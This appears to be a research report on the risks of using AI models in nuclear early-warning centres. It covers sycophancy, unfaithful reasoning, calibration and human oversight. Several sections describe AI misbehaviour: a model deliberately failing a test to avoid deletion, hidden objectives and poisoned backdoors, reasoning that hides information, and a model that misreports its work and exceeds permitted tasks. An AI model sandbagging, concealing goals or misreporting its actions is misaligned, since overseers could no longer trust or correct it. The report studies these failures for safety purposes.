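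For warning, the two explanations call for different precautions. A bias from the training texts would affect every use of the model, while a bias from the stated goal would depend on the instructions. A warning centre can choose its instructions, but none of them is neutral. A model might weigh the same ambiguous report differently if told "do not miss an attack" than if told "do not raise a false alarm".

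### Why models agree with their users

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models are trained on human approval. People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more like them. If people tend to prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as answers that exploit quirks in the people judging them instead of getting better.

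A well-known example is the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings. The quick reversal is somewhat reassuring, but the fault became obvious because so many people used the model every day. A warning centre would have few users and few real crises in which to notice such a fault.

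Training on human approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published every stage. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score before any training on human preferences was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. They attribute more of the sycophancy to the text the models first learn from and the example conversations that developers select. If the same holds for frontier models, a military could not fix sycophancy just by having officers rate the answers more strictly.

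In one of their tests, the model answered a mathematical or medical question, and the user then objected, at first simply and later with invented reasons and citations. After completing their training, the three models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 43% to 68% of cases. An officer in a warning centre who insisted that a track was a missile would put the same kind of pressure on a model.

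Greater capability does not seem to have removed sycophancy so far, and evidence on newer and larger models shows no clear decline. An early study by Perez and colleagues, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that larger models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Their messages concerned everyday and economic decisions, so sycophancy about military questions could have changed differently.

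The main experiment in the same paper is the optimists' best evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as how to invest money or update a belief, and recorded which way each person was leaning beforehand. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversations on average moved people away from their initial leanings and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The conversations probably helped because the chatbot also gave people useful information they had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank.

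A flattering model can therefore still be a useful adviser if it knows things its user doesn't, as might well be the case when an official has never heard of a particular research rocket. It would help less in a case like 1983, when Petrov's main question was whether to trust his own sensors. The participants also had little reason to defend their initial leaning, whereas a leader who has spent weeks warning of an attack may be slower to change their mind.

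### Asking for signs of war

The Soviet Union had a similar problem with human reporters. VRYAN, the program that compared American and Soviet strength, was part of a wider intelligence operation usually known as RYAN, in which the KGB instructed its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow asked for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings, and that officers reported them even when they did not believe an attack was coming. Moscow then saw the reports as confirming its fears.

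The order worked much like a leading question to a model. Lights in a ministry are evidence of an attack only if they burn late more often before a war than in an ordinary week. The KGB knew this, and in a February 1983 order, later published by Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew, it told its London officers to establish the normal level of activity at the buildings they watched. But a baseline is little help if officers report alarming signs they do not believe in. A model asked to list the signs of an attack would probably also produce a list, whether or not the signs were unusual. Its user could ask the better question of how often each sign appears in peacetime, but someone frightened might not think of it.

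KGB officers had careers to protect, while a model agrees because of patterns it learned in training, but the difference in speed may matter more. Reports from abroad took time to reach Moscow and shape its next order. A model can answer within seconds, and its answer can prompt a more alarmed question, so this cycle could repeat several times during one conference call.

Engineers can, however, test a model in a way that the KGB could not test its officers. They could give it the same intelligence file several times, with a user who expects an attack, a user who doubts it and a user who expresses no opinion. A user's opinion can be a legitimate reason for a model to change its estimate, because the user may know something, so the testers would assign the opinions at random to ensure they carried no information. Any consistent shift in the estimate would then measure sycophancy, even if the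 model's stated confidence were unreliable. None of the studies described here has run this test on judgments about whether a warning is real.

A warning centre could apply the same idea by having specialists write the questions before a crisis. Software could then put each question to the model twice, asking once for the strongest argument that an attack is under way and once for the strongest argument that it is not. The officers would see both answers, and the model would not see the officers' opinions. The weakness is that a new kind of false alarm may need a question that nobody foresaw.

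## Whether a model's explanations and stated confidence can be trusted

Even if a model gave the same answer however officers phrased the question, its stated reasons might have nothing to do with how it reached that answer. Officers need to distinguish three qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. A plausible explanation sounds right to a knowledgeable reader. A faithful explanation identifies the factors that produced the answer. A checkable explanation cites evidence that the reader can use to test the conclusion without trusting the model.

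Suppose a satellite detects a launch and a model classifies it as probably a space launch. Its explanation lists three reasons: the other country announced a launch for that morning, the site has launched satellites before, and the early track fits a path to orbit. But the data file also carried the label "exercise", left over from a drill. Without that label, the model would have classified the launch as a possible attack, because the early track fits several other paths equally well. The explanation is plausible, and an officer could confirm that all three reasons are true, but it is not faithful because it omits the label that changed the answer. Nothing in it would lead the officer to suspect that a leftover label might cause the model to classify a real attack as a space launch.

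An explanation can also be faithful but useless to an officer. It might correctly attribute the model's output to a faint flicker in the rocket plume that resembled earlier tests, but nobody could confirm this in a few minutes.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually can't see what produced a model's answer, but they can add an influence themselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. They ask a model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that a supposed expert's suggested answer could sway a model without the model's explanation mentioning the suggestion.

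Newer models write out long step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. These rates were still higher than those of older models. In a similar test, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

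Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions with six hints each. The models acknowledged an influential hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and their size hardly predicted the rate. His totals imply that hints changed about 29% of all answers, and that about 9% of all answers changed without the model acknowledging the hint. The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75% of the time in Young's test and 39% in the original, partly because Young's hints were blunter. Using a second automated grader raised the average across all models from 70% to 83%.

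How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of the influential hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 54% of those presented as a professor's opinion and 36% of those presented as an answer the model had supposedly given before. The last two have close counterparts in a warning centre. A general's opinion could enter the prompt, and a model that updates its assessment every minute would probably read its previous assessment each time.

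Officers would also have to see the model's chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a centre that displayed only the final answer would lose most of the warning signs. The typical chain of thought was about 830 to 3,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, depending on the model. An officer reading 250 words a minute would need roughly two and a half to eleven minutes to read it.

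*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and supports each answer with different reasoning.

### Three ways written reasoning can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

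| Problem | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it. |
| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra steps to compute its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. | Remove or alter steps and see whether the answer gets worse. |
| Hidden encoding | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader cannot see. | Reword the text and see whether the model does worse. |

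Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests, so a military buyer could not compare models on this point.

The recent trend is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Google DeepMind has said much the same of Gemini 4 Argon, though it still describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative. But Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models.

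Part of the cause may be how developers train reasoning models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the decline.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

The best evidence for the optimists comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted how the first would answer when one or two details changed, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

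(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the score would be 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations of itself contain some information that an outsider lacks.

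But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer who used one predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. Among the commercial models, larger ones were not clearly more faithful.

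A warning centre could run the same test with officers as the observers. An officer would read the model's explanation of one exercise and predict its verdict on another in which a radar was out of service. If officers predicted no better with the explanation than without it, it would be giving them little more than reassurance. Mayne and colleagues tested only choices between two options, with small changes between cases, and used models as observers, so the scores may not carry over to people judging a launch.

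### Reading the model's internals

Engineers could also examine a model's internal computation instead of relying on its own account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a technique called the Jacobian lens, which identifies the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. The researchers found that some of these patterns carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. When they blocked the patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities, according to Anthropic.

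In the leftover-label example, an engineer using such a technique might see a pattern for "exercise" become active and ask why the report never mentioned an exercise. This is a real advance on the situation the early critics described, in which nobody could say anything useful about the inside of a large network. But Anthropic also found that models mostly speak fluently and recall simple facts without these patterns, so a misremembered fact in a well-written report might leave little trace in them.

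No public study seems to have timed this kind of analysis or tried it with a warning crew. Computing the model's internal patterns may be quick, but somebody still has to work out which of them affected the answer. For now the technique would be more useful in the months before deployment, when engineers could find and fix faults such as the model being swayed by stray labels. To use it during an alarm, they would have to write automatic checks in advance, such as a notice whenever the internal patterns refer to an exercise and none is scheduled, and these checks would catch only the faults they had thought of.

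### Why models guess

An explanation may also simply be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary statistical pressures produce such fluent errors at two stages.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text resembling a huge body of writing. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from plausible false ones. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Nuclear warning involves many facts like this, such as the date or launch site of an obscure missile test.

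In the second stage, developers refine the model, and most of the tests they use to judge progress give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure therefore scores better on average by guessing, which earns 0.3 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

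Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each test and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess made with 30% confidence would then lose six points on average, so the model would do better to admit that it does not know. This is a sensible remedy for factual questions, but it would need changes for nuclear warning. The scheme treats all errors alike and does not penalize "I don't know", whereas a missed attack and a false alarm have different consequences, and a model that answers "I don't know" during an attack uses up time.

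Access to documents reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, since a model trained to guess may still guess when its search finds nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes to Xu and colleagues a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input. Critics who expect the problem to persist can cite this proof, but it does not establish how often errors must occur on the inputs that matter.

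### Error rates and stated confidence in 2026

Error rates have fallen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall updated in October 2026, includes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. In November 2025, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported for the leading models was 28%. The company has since changed the questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a drop this large is probably mostly real.

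A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, presumably because it declined nearly everything. A model with high accuracy can still give many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 46, so it must be wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. When the models give a definite answer, Claude is wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini. The questions are deliberately hard, and a warning model would have documents to consult. Still, a buyer who chose Claude for its higher accuracy would also get more wrong answers, fluently written.

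Declining to answer is a crude signal of uncertainty, and the Pentagon wants confidence scores from its missile-threat software. The best recent test of such scores is *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used a standard forecasting score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

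Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about what a model would score if it claimed certainty on every question and got 37% of them wrong. Within each family, larger models generally did better, but newer ones did not always. All 15 are older than the models now leading. The score also rewards knowledge, so it does not isolate calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy).

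On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave 25%, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options. That is encouraging, but the figure came from the number of options. A model asked whether a launch is an attack has two options, and answering 50% to express ignorance would be far too high on an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is tiny.

### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

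A model's stated confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where a warning officer would need it most. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method of adjusting confidence that carries a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee lapses when new cases differ from those used to set it up. When the language of the questions changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 points when confidence came from the model's own word probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its method, trained on mathematics problems, improved calibration on two unfamiliar sets of questions, but errors remained, and the results on a third, more distant set were harder to interpret.

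There may be a better signal inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hold well-calibrated information about whether their answers are right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Software could read this internal signal as a single number, which would suit a deadline of seconds far better than analyzing the model's reasoning. Unfamiliar data is again a problem, as *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that the gains from probes that read such signals did not consistently carry over to new kinds of question.

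Good average calibration can conceal this failure. Suppose a model states 99% confidence on 10,000 familiar tracks and gets 9,920 right. It also states 99% on 20 tracks of a new weapon and gets only 10 right. Over all 10,020 tracks it is right 99.1% of the time, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. A warning centre would have to measure calibration separately for new weapons, damaged sensors and crisis conditions.

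### Checkable evidence instead of explanations

If explanations and confidence scores are this unreliable, officers might do without them. On this view, they need to know whether the launch is an attack, not how the model reached its answer. DIU asks bidders for data provenance as well as transparent reasoning, and provenance may be more useful. Each claim in a report would link to the radar track, launch notice or intelligence cable behind it. Software could confirm within seconds that each record exists and contains the figures the model gave, and this check would be valid even if the model's stated reasoning were false.

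Such links guard well against invented facts, but they would not have exposed the error in the example of the leftover label, where every link would have led to a genuine record. The model weighed the evidence badly and left some of it out, and a list of supporting sources shows neither fault. Opening ten links at 20 seconds each would also take more than three minutes, about as long as leaders might have to decide after a submarine launch, and a persuasive report might discourage officers from opening any.

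Another check would be to rerun the model with one input removed at a time. If deleting the label raised the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to 50%, officers would see that something other than the stated reasons was driving the answer. With 20 inputs this takes 20 extra runs, which computers could do in parallel. The check could miss two inputs that supported the same wrong conclusion, since removing either alone might change nothing, and testing every pair would take another 190 runs. Each version would also need repeating because a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between identical runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

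The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions using models simple enough to understand, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A simple warning model might add points for a predicted impact on home territory and for radar confirmation, and subtract points for a launch notice. The displayed sum would be a faithful explanation because it is the calculation that produced the answer.

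Rudin also disputed the common belief, which Saltini shares, that transparent models have to be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial program whose workings were secret. Her argument is strongest where the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Raw infrared images and diplomatic cables are not, so a neural network would have to turn them into quantities first, and that step would still be opaque. Even so, a crew could more easily inspect a table of ten measurements and doubt one of them than doubt a verdict.

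A simple model also can't account for factors its designers left out. A points system written for ballistic missiles, like a narrow classifier, would wrongly count an empty radar screen as evidence against an attack while a glide vehicle was still below the horizon. A general-purpose model running beside it could report that the points system did not apply, and the officers could check this with a short calculation from the vehicle's height and distance.

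## Hidden objectives in a warning model

Linked records, repeated runs and simple points systems help officers catch a model that has weighed the evidence badly. They help less if the model weighs the evidence well but has learned an aim in training that nobody intended. Such a hidden objective can arise without malice, because training rewards a model for its outputs, and several aims may produce the same outputs on every example the developers used.

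Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, because nothing in training separated going right from reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues say that a program has a goal if assuming that it pursues some reward predicts its behaviour better than treating it as a fixed routine, whether or not it wants anything.

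### Why a wrong aim differs from an error

Suppose a model misses a missile's plume on one satellite scan in ten. If the errors are independent, it will miss the plume on ten scans in a row about once in ten billion attacks. A model with the wrong objective might detect the plume on all ten scans and report it on none, because the same objective would lead it to stay silent each time. This failure would also occur specifically when the wrong objective and the intended one call for different reports, which may be during a real attack.

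Unfamiliar data can also make a model fail on every scan, so the contrast is not absolute. But greater skill should reduce failures caused by incompetence, whereas *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that better understands its environment may pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

### A model that learns to avoid blame

Developers might train a warning model on years of live sensor data and on simulated attacks, subtracting one point for each false alarm and 100 points for each simulated attack the model misses. Raising an alarm would then give a better expected score whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. The developers intend to teach the model to detect attacks, but a model that had learned only to avoid penalties could score just as well.

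The model loses 100 points if it stays silent during a simulated attack. It has never lost points for staying silent on live data, because no live data contained an attack. If the simulations differ from live data in some detectable way, such as cleaner background noise, the model can get a perfect score by raising alarms only on simulations.

| Situation | In the training data? | Model that detects attacks | Model that avoids penalties |
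|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Harmless rocket launch | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Simulated attack | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Real attack | No | Alarm | Silent |

A warning model with a hidden objective could pass every drill and build up a spotless record in service, whereas a detector that never raised an alarm would fail its first drill.

A general-purpose model that writes assessments could avoid blame in ways that are harder to notice. If reviewers marked down every definite statement that proved wrong, the model might learn to describe anything ambiguous as "a possible attack, pending confirmation". That phrase is never wrong, and every record cited to support it could be genuine. But after a submarine launch, waiting for confirmation could use up all the time the president has to decide.

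Officers may also hesitate for fear of a reprimand. The United States vets people in nuclear jobs through its Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda argues in a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists that the program will need to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command and control. An officer who fears a reprimand still knows that a missed attack would be far worse. Evaluators cannot tell from test scores alone whether a model's training gave that fact any weight.

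In the coin game, the program went for the coin far more often when Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In a maze version, though, the program kept heading for the usual corner until the researchers varied the reward's position quite widely. Developers of a warning model could try a similar remedy by inserting simulated missiles into recordings of real sensor data. They would have to do this on computers separate from the live warning system, since the false alarm of November 1979 began when simulated attack data reached a live display. The inserted missiles would also have to match real ones in every way the model could detect, and developers can correct only the differences they notice.

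### Behaviour that someone plants

An adversary could also poison the training data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave in unwanted ways when it meets a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger. They found that 100 of these documents were too few but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

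Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text. If that share were 0.1%, as in one earlier study, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training text. Larger training sets therefore protect a model much less than people had thought, at least up to this size.

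However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model and to notice. Nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents could teach a model to mistake an attack for an exercise. When Souly and colleagues planted a switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened it. An attacker would also need to get the trigger into the warning model's input at the right time, perhaps in a planted report.

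In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training methods. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived, and in some cases the training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so the models only appeared safe.

Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that identified 36 of 41 models with simple backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reports that specialised training can weaken a backdoor even when the defenders do not know the trigger. The detection method works mainly on fixed triggers, and its developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found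 phrases closely related to the trigger in a rebuilt version of the 2024 model without setting off the backdoor, so an engineer would at least know where to look.

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, has studied the problem for years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model. They also consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible triggers to search.

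They found that models often develop similar weaknesses without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The warning model that raises alarms only on simulations would have such a weakness, and an enemy who discovered it could plan an attack around it.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors can look for a hidden objective before a model enters service. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this, then asked four teams of auditors to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. It also describes a study in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose. A warning model that withheld warnings of real attacks would resemble the underperforming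 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which would be a serious flaw in a model assessing a Russian launch. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary questioning, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. With the best additional tool, which generated varied prompts for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals did less well than the best prompting tools. Against the models whose training made them most resistant, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved much on ordinary questioning.

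Suppose officials believe there is a 10% chance that a new warning model has a hidden objective. If an audit finds 58% of such objectives and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If the audit finds only 22%, the chance falls to 8%. Real audits could do better, because a military could give experts and much stronger AI auditors months to work. They could also do worse, because Haiku was told that there was a behaviour to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually.

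### Telling a test from real use

An audit is of little use if the model behaves differently in tests, and such behaviour also matters for any decision to approve the model. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

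*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and coding sessions. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

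A model may recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to calling this ability "awareness", because an image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is fair, but it does not help the warning centre. The model in the blame-avoidance example only has to tell simulated data from live data, which it can likewise do without any knowledge of itself.

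Engineers might be able to detect this sorting from a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple readings of these signals separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with best scores above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. If similar readings separated drills from live data in a warning model, engineers would know that its drill results were suspect.

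### How far the evidence reaches

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The critics argue that many AI experiments give a model a goal, point it towards an unethical way of achieving it, and treat the result as evidence of the model's own tendencies. The chemistry test is open to this criticism, since the note supplied the motive. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

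Studies of planted objectives can show how well auditors find them, but not how often ordinary training produces them. The blame-avoidance example doesn't depend on those studies. Langosco and colleagues had to fix the coin's position to make two aims look identical. Nuclear warning already has this ambiguity, because no live recording contains an attack.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had no planted goal, in September 2026 after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished. Training against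 one fault may have worsened another, as penalties for false alarms might in a warning model, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause. A false account of completed work also does not prove a hidden objective. In a warning centre, the practical danger would be a model reporting that it had checked the radar data when it had not.

Sceptics can also argue that a warning model would have little room to act on a goal. Developers could freeze its weights, feed it only sensor data and let it return only a number. Without tools, it could not send messages or alter other systems, which rules out most of the worrying scenarios. It could still withhold an alarm. Letting the model flag doubts about an alarm but not suppress it would prevent this only if the existing software kept running separately and raised its own alarms. A general-purpose model that selects and summarises intelligence has more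 ways to mislead, because officers may never see what it left out.

### Whether capability helps

Greater capability probably raises the risk of hidden objectives and improves the tools for finding them. Newer models are better at recognising tests, and poisoning a model does not seem to take more documents when its training set is larger. But more capable models should also be better auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditor often used its tools poorly without extra help, and they say this problem may shrink as auditors become more capable. Their main results come from one auditor and one base model, so the results cannot show whether concealment or detection gains more when both models improve.

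A government could put a small, frozen model in the warning centre and audit it with the most capable models available, so that the auditors improve while the warning model stays the same. The small model would lack some of the general knowledge that optimists expect to help in unfamiliar cases. If the government used the newest frontier model for warning instead, its AI auditors could at best be about as capable as the model they were examining.

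## Assessments that human officers cannot check

Suppose frontier models are right more often than any officer, and one classifies a launch as the start of an attack. If the officer on duty can verify the assessment in time, the model seems to add little, because the officer could have reached the same conclusion alone. If the officer cannot verify it, human control means deciding whether to trust it. Greater capability should make unverifiable assessments more common, since better models are used to find what people miss.

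Superhuman output is easier to accept in fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a simple program can check every step. A chess player who doubts a program's move can play out the replies. In attack warning, later sensor data can raise or lower the estimated likelihood of an attack, but only an impact confirms it, and by then leaders can no longer launch before the missiles land.

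### Evidence the officer had missed

An assessment that officers can verify may still be very useful, because searching often takes longer than checking. Suppose 400 reports arrive during a crisis, and one of them is a notice of a research launch that matches the track on the screen. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each report would need more than two hours to read them all. A model could find the notice in seconds, and the officer could confirm it in another 20 seconds.

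*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes something similar in question-answering. It reports that teams of people and AI systems got 81.7% of answers right, while the people alone got slightly more than a third right. Using the best AI on each team, chosen with hindsight, would have given only about three quarters. People can evidently recognise some correct answers that they could not have found themselves. They depended heavily on the AI, though, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both available AI responses.

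This kind of help is less useful when the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested one form of assistance on 122 difficult questions. The assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

Pointing an officer to evidence also works better for exposing a false alarm than for confirming a real one. A single genuine launch notice can nearly prove that an alarm is false. To confirm an attack, the officer must rule out every innocent explanation, and no single record can do that. The model might search everything and find no such explanation, but the officer could not repeat the search to check the result.

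### What people do with advice

People can follow a machine that is wrong (automation bias) or reject one that is right (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed it after about 20% of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% among people with middling knowledge and fell to 16% among those with the most. These figures measure reliance, not error, because they include changes to both right and wrong answers.

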